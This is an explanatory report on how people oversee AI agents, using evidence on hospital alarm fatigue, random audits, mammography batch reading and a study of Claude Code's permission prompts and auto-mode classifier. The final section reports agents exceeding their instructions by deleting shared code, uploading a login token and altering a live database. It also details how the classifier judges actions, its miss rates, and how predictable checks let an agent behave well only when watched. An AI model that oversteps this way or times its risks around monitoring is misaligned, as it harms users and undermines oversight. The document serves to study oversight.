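False alarms also take time. In the interval-rule example, the combined loss from reviews and undetected mistakes was 7.7 minutes an hour for an agent that made one mistake every ten hours. If that agent takes 100 actions an hour, 1 in 1,000 is a mistake. A trigger that catches 90 percent of mistakes as they happen reduces the loss to 2.4 minutes an hour, a saving of 5.3. If each alarm takes a minute to answer, the trigger with a 5 percent false-alarm rate uses 5.1 minutes an hour, nearly the whole saving, while the one with a 0.5 percent rate uses 0.6.

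The noisy trigger compares worse if only the overseer's attention counts. The trigger saves less than 3 minutes of scheduled review an hour, so the noisy version takes more attention than it saves.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

These sums assume that the overseer answers every alarm properly, but most participants in one laboratory experiment did not. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports that 138 students worked on a demanding manual task while alarms went off, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The others tended to answer all of them or none.

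Matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike, because a person who skips three in four at random also skips three in four of the real ones. If only 1 in 56 alarms were real, an overseer who matched that rate by responding to 1 in 56 at random would catch fewer than 2 percent of the dangerous actions, even with a trigger that flags 90 percent of them. This estimate extrapolates far below the reliabilities in the experiment. It also assumes that the overseer has no other information about which alarms are real, and nurses usually do.

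For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 87 percent in intensive care and 99 percent on the general ward were nonactionable. When an alarm sounded in a room with no staff in it, nurses took a median of 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward to reach the patient or look in through a window. They responded more slowly when the same patient had produced more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. The Hospitalist reported that they took over twice as long after 80 or more of these alarms as after 29 or fewer.

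This fits alarm fatigue, but the sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were, and a very sick patient can cause both more alarms and more work. In a second video study by Bonafide's group, however, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes on average, while those with more than two took 10.6. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal arrhythmias and 10.4 for other alarms. They were also about twice as fast when the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention.

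The second study suggests that nurses were estimating fairly well which alarms mattered. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) reports that they responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. However, AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that fewer than 1 percent of the alarms were actionable, so that average comes from few cases. Neither study rules out fatigue that builds up over years on a noisy ward and affects every nurse in the sample equally.

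Newer evidence also points to selective attention. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and the less severe clinical ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to the most severe alarms by one second, while fewer than 5 extra slowed the response to the less severe ones by the same amount. The effect on the less severe alarms was still small, as 48 more alarms an hour would add about 10 seconds to the response. The researchers could not tell which alarms were true, and pressing a confirmation button does not prove that anyone examined the patient.

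Someone overseeing agents needs alarms they can tell apart. The nurses in the first Philadelphia study also got a text message for most clinical alarms, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor". An alert that reads "agent 4 needs review" is no better. One that names the action, the amount and the recipient lets the overseer judge which alarm to respond to first, as the nurses did when they knew the patient. That judgment can be wrong, most often when a danger looks routine.

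### Changing the trigger

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but this usually means missing more real dangers. It is often better to add a delay, so that the monitor sounds only if the problem persists for a few seconds. Drew and colleagues report an earlier estimate that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could eliminate 70 percent of alarms. That estimate came from replaying recorded data, so it could not show how the longer delay would have affected patients.

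Drew and colleagues' own data show how much depends on the length of the delay. They found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device kept correcting it. Only 25 of these episodes lasted 10 seconds or more, so a 10-second delay would have removed 85 percent of the alarms. Twelve lasted at least 30 seconds, and all twelve were life-threatening, so they considered a 30-second delay too extreme. The same approach could work for an agent that is slowly drifting off its task, where a monitor might wait for three odd steps in a row, but it would not help against a single command that deletes a database.

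Better use of the available information can reduce false alarms without the delay. In more than 90 percent of the false alarms for a stopped or pausing heart, at least one of the seven traces showed a heartbeat. The charity could similarly have software compare each payment with the hotel's invoice. This would catch the €8,000 deposit that should have been €800. Unlike a rule that stops every payment above €500, it would let the correct ones through.

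Someone also has to be able to adjust the trigger. Nurses on the Philadelphia wards needed a physician's order to change an alarm limit, and most Israeli hospitals have historically reserved the decision for physicians, according to *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). The San Francisco nurses could adjust many settings themselves but often left the defaults in place. Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor should propose a change when one alarm keeps repeating. If changing a limit is too easy, a person who wants quiet may choose one that is too loose. The Joint Commission lists setting limits outside the safe range among the dangerous responses to constant noise.

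*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of reducing or stopping the use of pressure pads that alert staff when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Eighteen wards in Melbourne began with their usual practice, then moved in a random order to reduced use or none. Hospital representatives had decided beforehand that the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed days.

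The estimated increase with reduced use was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed days, with an upper confidence limit just below 2. With no alarms, the estimate was 0.90 and the limit was 3.68, so a harmful increase remained possible. Wards met the target for reduced use in only 22 of the 45 months they spent in that condition, which makes the result less certain than one would expect from a randomised trial. Still, these alarms plausibly prevented few falls. Pu and colleagues cite earlier observations that 52 percent of activations were false and that a nurse who was not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to respond. A person can fall in much less time. An alarm about an agent's action has the same weakness unless the software holds the action until the overseer answers.

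Training seems to help a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses dealt effectively with 38.9 percent of alarms before receiving a manual and 46.9 percent afterwards. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 publications on quieter units and found that the benefits varied. They found little direct evidence on whether the improvements lasted or how they affected nurses' ability to spot a deteriorating patient. The evidence that hospitals can reduce the number of alarms is much stronger than the evidence that doing so protects patients.

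### Random checks of unflagged work

A trigger can also fail to fire when there is danger, and a log of alarms doesn't record these misses. In the San Francisco study, the nurse scientists judged only alarms that had occurred, so their 88.8 percent figure doesn't measure how many arrhythmias the monitors missed.

Some silent failures are easy to guard against. When interference lasts too long, the San Francisco monitors stop detecting arrhythmias and sound a continuous foghorn tone to warn the staff. Software that watches an agent can likewise raise an alarm when it loses access to the agent's log. But this doesn't help when the trigger is running normally and misses a dangerous action. An overseer can plant a fake dangerous action to see whether the alarm goes off, though this tests only for dangers that somebody has thought of. To find the others, a person has to check real work that the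 trigger did not flag.

Checking a small random sample of unflagged actions puts an upper limit on how common such misses are. If a share q of unflagged actions is bad, the chance of finding nothing wrong in n checks is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives q ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 random checks turn up no errors, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate among unflagged actions is below 1 percent.

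The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer spots only half of them, the limit rises to 6/n. The rule also requires a random sample, since 300 clean results from the shortest and easiest items are weak evidence about the rest.

When dangerous actions are rare, confirming that a trigger misses few of them takes many hours of review. The trigger with a 5 percent false-alarm rate leaves about 1 dangerous action among every 9,500 actions it does not flag. Confirming a rate that low would take about 28,500 checks that find no danger, or 475 hours at a minute each. Even showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 such checks, or 50 hours, and the rate would be roughly 1 in 1,000 if the trigger caught nothing.

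Random checks are therefore much better at revealing common failures than at ruling out rare ones. They are more useful if the overseer concentrates them where a missed error would matter most. Suppose an agent has made 2,000 unflagged payments and the overseer reads 150 of them at random without finding a mistake. The error rate is then probably below 2 percent, which still allows for up to 40 bad payments. Finding a mistake is more informative than setting an upper limit on the error rate, because the example shows what kind of action the trigger misses.

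The timing of these checks should be random too. Someone who inspects after every 20 actions may always see the same part of a repeating task, such as the last row of a 20-row form, and miss errors in the other rows. A fixed schedule also lets an agent, or a person misusing one, behave well when a check is due and take risks just after it. If each action has the same independent chance of inspection, the timing of past checks doesn't help predict the next one.

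Random checks sometimes leave long gaps, which increases the average time between an error and the next check. That time is 30 minutes with a check every hour on the hour, but 60 minutes with checks at completely random moments that average one an hour. Making one check at a random minute within each hour reduces it to 35 minutes, although anyone who notices that this hour's check has happened knows there will be no more checks until the next hour.

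## Batch review in breast screening and phone notifications

A reviewer who checks random samples of an agent's unflagged work has to read many harmless actions to find one mistake. Breast screening involves the same kind of reading on a huge scale. Centres X-ray the women first, and specialists read the images later, many at a sitting. Holding cases or requests back to review them together is called batching. One trial of how to organise the reading covered more than a million women. The experiments that varied the timing of batches are much smaller and concern phones and email.

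### How reading mammograms resembles checking an agent

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. In European programmes, two specialists usually read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. English centres group the women screened at one place on one day into a list, typically of about 35, and many readers go through several lists without a break. Cancer is rare among the women screened. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed data on 1,069,566 women, of whom 8,761, or about 1 in 122, had cancer found by screening. Some programmes now also have software that independently assesses each image.

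An overseer who reviews a day's log from an agent has a similar job. The log is long, few entries are wrong, and every entry comes with the agent's own account of what it did.

But English screening readers are qualified specialists who must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and they do nothing else while reading. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other work competes for attention, so an overseer who is also doing their own job will probably do worse. Mammograms also show the same few standard views, while an agent's log can be about anything. Radiologists eventually learn whether they were right, because biopsies settle the suspicious cases and a cancer registry records many of the cancers they missed. Few overseers of agents get feedback like that, so batch review in screening is probably close to its best.

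### Reversing the second reader's list

In England, both readers normally went through a list in the same order. If detection falls as a session goes on, both would be most likely to miss cancers in the same women, those at the end of the list. The CO-OPS trial tested a simple remedy, having the second reader work through the list backwards. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the trial's protocol, proposes that the readers would then disagree more often, because a cancer that one missed late in the list would reach the other early. Each disagreement would prompt another look.

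The trial ran for a year in 46 centres and covered about 1.2 million women. Reversing the order did not change the number of cancers found (Taylor-Phillips et al., *JAMA*, 2016).

There may have been no decline to correct, or the lists may have been too short to show one. At the average of 69 seconds per woman, a list of 35 takes 40 minutes, and at the median of 36 seconds it takes 21. Mackworth's participants got worse after half an hour, and many screening readers would have finished a list by then. Most centres also let the second reader see the first reader's decision, which could have reduced any benefit from having a fresh reader.

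The 2024 analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues followed readers over longer stretches, through as many as 200 women. It used the time of each decision to join consecutive lists into sessions, counting 20 minutes without a decision as a break. Readers recalled 4.66 percent of women at the start of a session, 3.69 percent by the hundredth woman and 3.24 percent by the two-hundredth. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55. The share of cancers they found did not change significantly, so nearly all the women they stopped recalling were healthy. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between recalling 4.66 percent and 3.24 percent amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

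The result for cancers is less precise than "no decline" suggests. The estimated odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2 percent for every five additional women. Compounded, that is a fall of about 4 percent over 100 women and 8 percent over 200, and the 95 percent confidence interval at 200 runs from a 21 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which found a fall of 5 percent over the first 100 cases. The two estimates are close, and the main difference is that the Norwegian one was statistically significant. By the hundredth case, readers in Norway found 0.2 fewer cancers and made 10 fewer false recalls per 1,000 women, or about 50 false recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. Whether an overseer of AI agents should accept a similar trade depends on how much damage a missed action would do.

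Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers become more reluctant to recall women and stop searching each image sooner, but remain just as able to tell cancer from healthy tissue. A reader who starts out recalling women on very slight signs can become stricter for a while and miss few extra cancers. A reader who is already strict would miss more by doing the same, which may be why the effect on cancer detection was clearer in Norway.

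The trial's design helps rule out the possibility that the women at the end of a list simply looked healthier. In the reversed lists, the two readers read the women's mammograms in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. However, readers chose when to stop and could take a break if they felt their attention slipping, so the data don't show what happens to people who have to keep going.

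### What breaks do

A half-hour rest fully restored detection in Mackworth's experiment, but in screening, breaks seem mainly to make readers more cautious again. After breaks of at least eight hours, readers initially recalled about 5 percent of women, compared with 4.7 percent when breaks as short as 20 minutes were included. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had already found that seven readers at one English centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

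*Take a break* describes a smaller experiment in which readers examined three-dimensional mammograms in two-hour sessions. Those who had a break felt less tired and their blinking showed fewer signs of fatigue, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The readers were experienced, and the number of cases may have been too small to show an effect. Nobody has shown that breaks help readers find more cancers in breast screening, though there are good reasons to let people rest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose their own breaks and read up to 200 women's mammograms without interruption if they want to.

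Long batches therefore do not always lower detection. In breast screening, the likely loss is a few percent over sessions that often last more than an hour. One reason may be that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader finishes with it, while a skip of Mackworth's pointer was gone a second later. Pace also matters. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who showed little decline when bags came at a low or medium rate, and a clearer decline when they came fast.

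For an overseer, this favours reading a finished log at their own speed, as mammograms are read, over watching a live feed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against applying laboratory findings on vigilance to real work without testing them there. The same caution applies to using their radiology findings for the oversight of agents.

### When the machine's suggestion is wrong

The English readers in CO-OPS worked without AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how incorrect AI suggestions affect readers. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with an AI system's suggested rating beside each case. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

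*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* shows that readers chose the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent for inexperienced readers, 24.8 percent for moderately experienced readers and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. These figures imply an overall score of about 62 percent for the least experienced group and 70 percent for the most experienced, and a person who copied every suggestion without looking at an image would also have scored 70 percent.

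This early experiment was somewhat artificial, since few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong in 30 percent of cases. A wrong rating on a scale is also not the same as a missed cancer. The figures compare ratings made after right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether the radiologists would have done better without AI. Still, the effect is very large. When the suggestion was wrong, over half of the most experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong too.

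Later work has found the same bias elsewhere, though its size varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. Where the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of scans as unremarkable without AI and 23 percent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the very experienced readers could be due to chance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. A note under an agent's output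 reminding the overseer that the agent can make mistakes may therefore have very little effect.

### Giving the riskiest cases a second reader

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, tested using AI risk scores to decide how much human attention each case would get. Software randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every case without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each case from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read the cases that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's cases to read.

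The AI also marked suspicious spots on images with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they had to read the image before turning on the marks. This resembles having the charity's overseer read the hotel's invoice before seeing the agent's figure, to guard against automation bias.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported how cancers were distributed among roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

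| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per case | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The highest-risk cases accounted for about an eighth of all readings and 85 percent of the cancers found. Uniform double reading would have required another 30,464 readings in the lowest-risk band. The cancer counts include only cancers that a radiologist found, so on their own they cannot show how many the single readers missed.

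To measure that, researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a screening that did not find them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results. In the table, "sensitivity" is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and "specificity" is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared. The workload figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

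| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for every case |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Nobody measured the time saved. At 50 cases an hour, avoiding 48,444 readings would save about 970 hours, if the remaining cases took no longer than average.

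The result for interval cancers is weaker. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12 percent reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the standard for being no worse.

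Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding a cancer earlier can make it easier to treat, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, which might have progressed, and that low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

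MASAI compared risk-based allocation of attention with uniform double reading, but it introduced the marks and visible risk scores at the same time. The allocation reduced the number of readings, while the marks and scores probably account for the extra cancers found, since taking a second radiologist away from 93 percent of cases is unlikely to reveal more cancer. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists slower to recall low-risk cases and slower to dismiss high-risk ones, deliberately using the bias that Dratsch and colleagues measured.

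The radiologists don't seem to have accepted every alarm. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but Hernström and colleagues report that only 38.9 percent of these women were recalled. Lång and colleagues still warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI once they believe it is safe.

Other trials have divided the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The radiologist and AI together found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, though this result is consistent with no difference. The review advises against averaging such trials with MASAI, because they were designed to answer different questions.

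An overseer could copy the MASAI arrangement by reading every payment once and asking a colleague to read the riskiest few as well. A radiologist still looked at every case in the trial, so it does not support leaving low-risk actions unread. Overseers also lack the two-year follow-up used to count misses in the trial, so to count their own they would need second readings of randomly chosen low-risk payments.

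### Experiments with phones and email

None of the screening trials varied when people reviewed. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomised the timing of interruptions. They installed an app on the phones of 237 people in India, most of them employed. For two weeks, the app delivered notifications as they arrived, hourly, three times a day (9am, 3pm and 9pm) or not at all. Everyone could still open an app to check for messages.

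Compared with people who got notifications as usual, those who got them three times a day reported less stress and fewer lapses of attention, and felt more productive. These differences were moderate, at around 0.6 standard deviations. The three-times-a-day group unlocked their phones 37 times a day on average, compared with 57 in the usual group, but worried more about missing important notifications.

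People who received notifications hourly felt less interrupted than those who received them as usual, but no other measure differed clearly between the two groups. People who received no notifications were more anxious than those who received them as usual, and no more attentive. Fitz and colleagues suggest that worrying about what they might be missing used up the attention they should have saved by not being interrupted. If that is right, an overseer who turns off an agent's messages without setting a time to read them may not gain much.

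Fitz and colleagues excluded about 31 percent of the people who started the study for completing too few surveys. They also tested more than 20 outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

An earlier experiment found a smaller benefit. Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, asked 124 adults to check their email three times a day for one week and as often as they could for another, in random order. Participants checked about 5 times a day in the restricted week and 13 in the unrestricted week. Their daily stress averaged 1.46 in the restricted week and 1.55 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 4. When they looked back over each week, they rated the two equally stressful and equally productive. They answered about the same number of emails in both.

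The participants had volunteered for a study aimed at people who sometimes felt overwhelmed by email, and they had some freedom over when to check their email. Kushlev and Dunn acknowledge that the stress result could have arisen by chance because they tested many outcomes.

Both studies measured stress and how attentive or distracted people felt. Neither gave people anything to inspect or counted the errors they caught. They support batching as a way to make interruptions more bearable, but they don't show that an overseer who answers requests three times a day judges them better. Seeing similar requests together might help. In a list of six hotel deposits, one of €8,000 would stand out if the others were about €800. But a long list could also bring on approval fatigue, and neither experiment tested either possibility.

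### The cost of making requests wait

With hourly batches, a request waits half an hour on average. On the three-times-a-day schedule, a message that arrived at a random moment between 9am and 9pm waited three hours on average, and one that arrived just after 9pm waited until morning.

In return, the overseer less often has to recall what each agent was doing. If recalling takes 2 minutes, judging each request takes 1 minute, and each agent makes 6 requests an hour, then answering requests one at a time takes 6 × (2 + 1) = 18 minutes per agent each hour, so one person could manage only three agents. Answering all six together takes 2 + 6 = 8 minutes per agent, so the same person could manage seven.

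Hourly batching works only if the agents have something else to do while they wait. An agent that needs an answer after every ten minutes of work, and can't continue without it, would be idle for fifty minutes of each hour. It would also make only one request an hour, so there would be nothing to batch.

The best interval between batches follows from the same reasoning as the interval rule. If opening a batch takes s minutes, r requests arrive per hour and each hour that a request waits costs h minutes, the hourly cost is s/T + rhT/2. The best interval is:

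T = √(2s/(rh))

With s = 2 and r = 6, the best interval is 49 minutes if an hour's wait reduces useful work by 1 minute, and about 15 minutes if it reduces it by 10. The overseer therefore gains less from making an agent wait when the agent depends more on the answer.

Requests differ in urgency, so a single interval will suit some of them badly. Fitz and colleagues list treating all notifications equally as one limitation of their experiment. The Swedish trial flagged the top 1 percent of cases in the radiologists' list so that the radiologists could read those first. The charity's overseer could likewise have an agent interrupt immediately about a room that the hotel will release at noon, but hold questions about the menu until three. This requires a trigger that identifies urgent requests, and if it wrongly classes the room request as routine, the overseer won't see the request until after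 the hotel has released the room.

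## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until 2026, it normally stopped before each of these actions and waited for the user to approve or reject it, as if nearly every request were urgent. Within five months, Anthropic replaced most of these permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions before they run. The company justified the change partly with an experiment in which people stopped about one dangerous command in seven and the classifier stopped about eight in nine. Anthropic sells the product that the results favour, but the experiment is still worth examining because direct measurements of how well people answer permission prompts are rare.

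### From prompts to auto mode

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, reports that Claude Code needed permission to edit files, run shell commands or read files outside its starting folder. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, and one line can delete a folder or publish a password. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the permission prompts made it impossible to start a large task and walk away.

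Users who wanted fewer prompts could either switch off the checks entirely or run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections its commands can reach. If they used a sandbox, they had to configure it for each new capability.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. It also described incidents inside the company in which agents deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

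Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which the classifier takes over most approvals. It began as a research preview for teams. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an approval rate of 97 percent and announced that new sessions on most paid plans would start in auto mode. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that the change took effect on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

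By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Non-interactive runs and sessions in organisations configured for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still started in manual mode. Users can switch modes at any time.

### What the classifier judges

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows the agent to read and search files, and to edit files inside the project folder, where the user can normally review the changes through version control. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

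The classifier's input consists mainly of the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. But without this material, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or invented it.

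The classifier decides whether an action could do serious damage and, if so, whether the user authorised it. By default it blocks actions such as mass deletions, sending private data to outsiders, weakening security settings and changing systems that other people share. A vague request does not count as permission, so "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting versions of the code from a shared server. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, a user who wants to allow a blocked action must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. In March the rules blocked the agent from sending code straight to a project's main branch, but the current defaults allow it.

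A user can also set a boundary in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will enforce it until the user lifts it. This is a convenient way to schedule a check, but it isn't completely reliable, because the classifier rereads the conversation for every decision and the message containing the boundary can be dropped when the software condenses a long session.

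The March version worked in two stages. The first quickly allowed or flagged each action, leaning towards blocking. The second reasoned through any flagged action before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
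| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms, but it also let more dangerous actions through. If Anthropic had sent the first stage's flags to the user instead, the user would have had to answer about 850 harmless requests for every 10,000 harmless actions. To match the second stage, the user would also have had to stop 89 percent of the flagged dangerous actions (0.89 × 93.4 ≈ 83 percent).

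### When the decision returns to a person

Escalation means passing an action to a human instead of letting it run automatically. In auto mode, a single block does not usually cause escalation. The agent receives the classifier's reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue, while the user gets a notification and can overrule the block. Permission prompts return only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and users cannot change either threshold. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

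At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to accumulate 20 false blocks. Three false blocks in a row are probably more common than that rate suggests, because an agent may retry something similar and be blocked by the same rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The blocks that return the decision to a person may therefore have little to do with how risky the action is.

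In a non-interactive run, there may be nobody to ask. The March version ended such a run when it reached either threshold. The current version blocks the action and lets the agent continue.

Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This saves users a lot of attention, but whether it reduces safety depends on what problems users were catching when they answered the prompts.

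### What approval rates can show

Claude Code's 97 percent approval rate could result from careful review if nearly all the requests were safe, though Anthropic argues that it suggests many users click without reading. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous requests will approve 99.9 percent. Users rejected 30 requests in 1,000, so at that level of danger they must have rejected many for other reasons, such as a clumsy approach or a change of mind. It is impossible to tell from the approval rate whether the dangerous request was among those 30.

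The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also hard to interpret, and Anthropic does not explain it. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have made fewer objectionable requests. Some users who disliked prompts had presumably moved to auto mode by August, which would change who was still answering them.

Claude Code can write a plan and wait for approval before it changes any files. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, 13 times the rate at which they reject individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything by reflex. A plan comes up less often than a permission prompt and shows where the steps lead. The charity's overseer might approve an €800 payment on sight but object to a plan that pays the deposit before comparing hotels.

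However, rejecting a plan is also the normal way to revise it. The menu option "No, keep planning" lets the user tell the agent what to change. A programmer who rejects a plan because they prefer a different design has not caught a dangerous action. The 39 percent figure is good evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't establish that they find more of the errors in them.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that they found the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed every shell command and another 43 percent allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If these are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote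 a rule wrote a very broad one, but if they are shares of rule-writers, about half of them did, or about a quarter of all users. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks switched off.

So in manual mode, commands often ran without anyone looking at them. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, so those commands go to the classifier. This may be an important part of its benefit, and it doesn't depend on the classifier judging better than an attentive person.

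### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

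The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89.0 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked the same 137 commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
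| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could veto a command, together they would block 943, or 89.6 percent, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6 percent of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 16. They caught 6, so the commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to recognise too.

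The extra protection therefore takes a great deal of attention. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and a person spends five seconds on each request. Without a classifier, a person who performs like these testers would stop one dangerous command for every 7,400 requests, or about 10 hours of prompts. If the same person checked everything a classifier would otherwise let through, they would stop one more dangerous command for roughly every 175,000 requests, or more than 240 hours of prompts. The real frequency of dangerous requests is unknown, but at any frequency the second task takes about 24 times as much work per dangerous command stopped.

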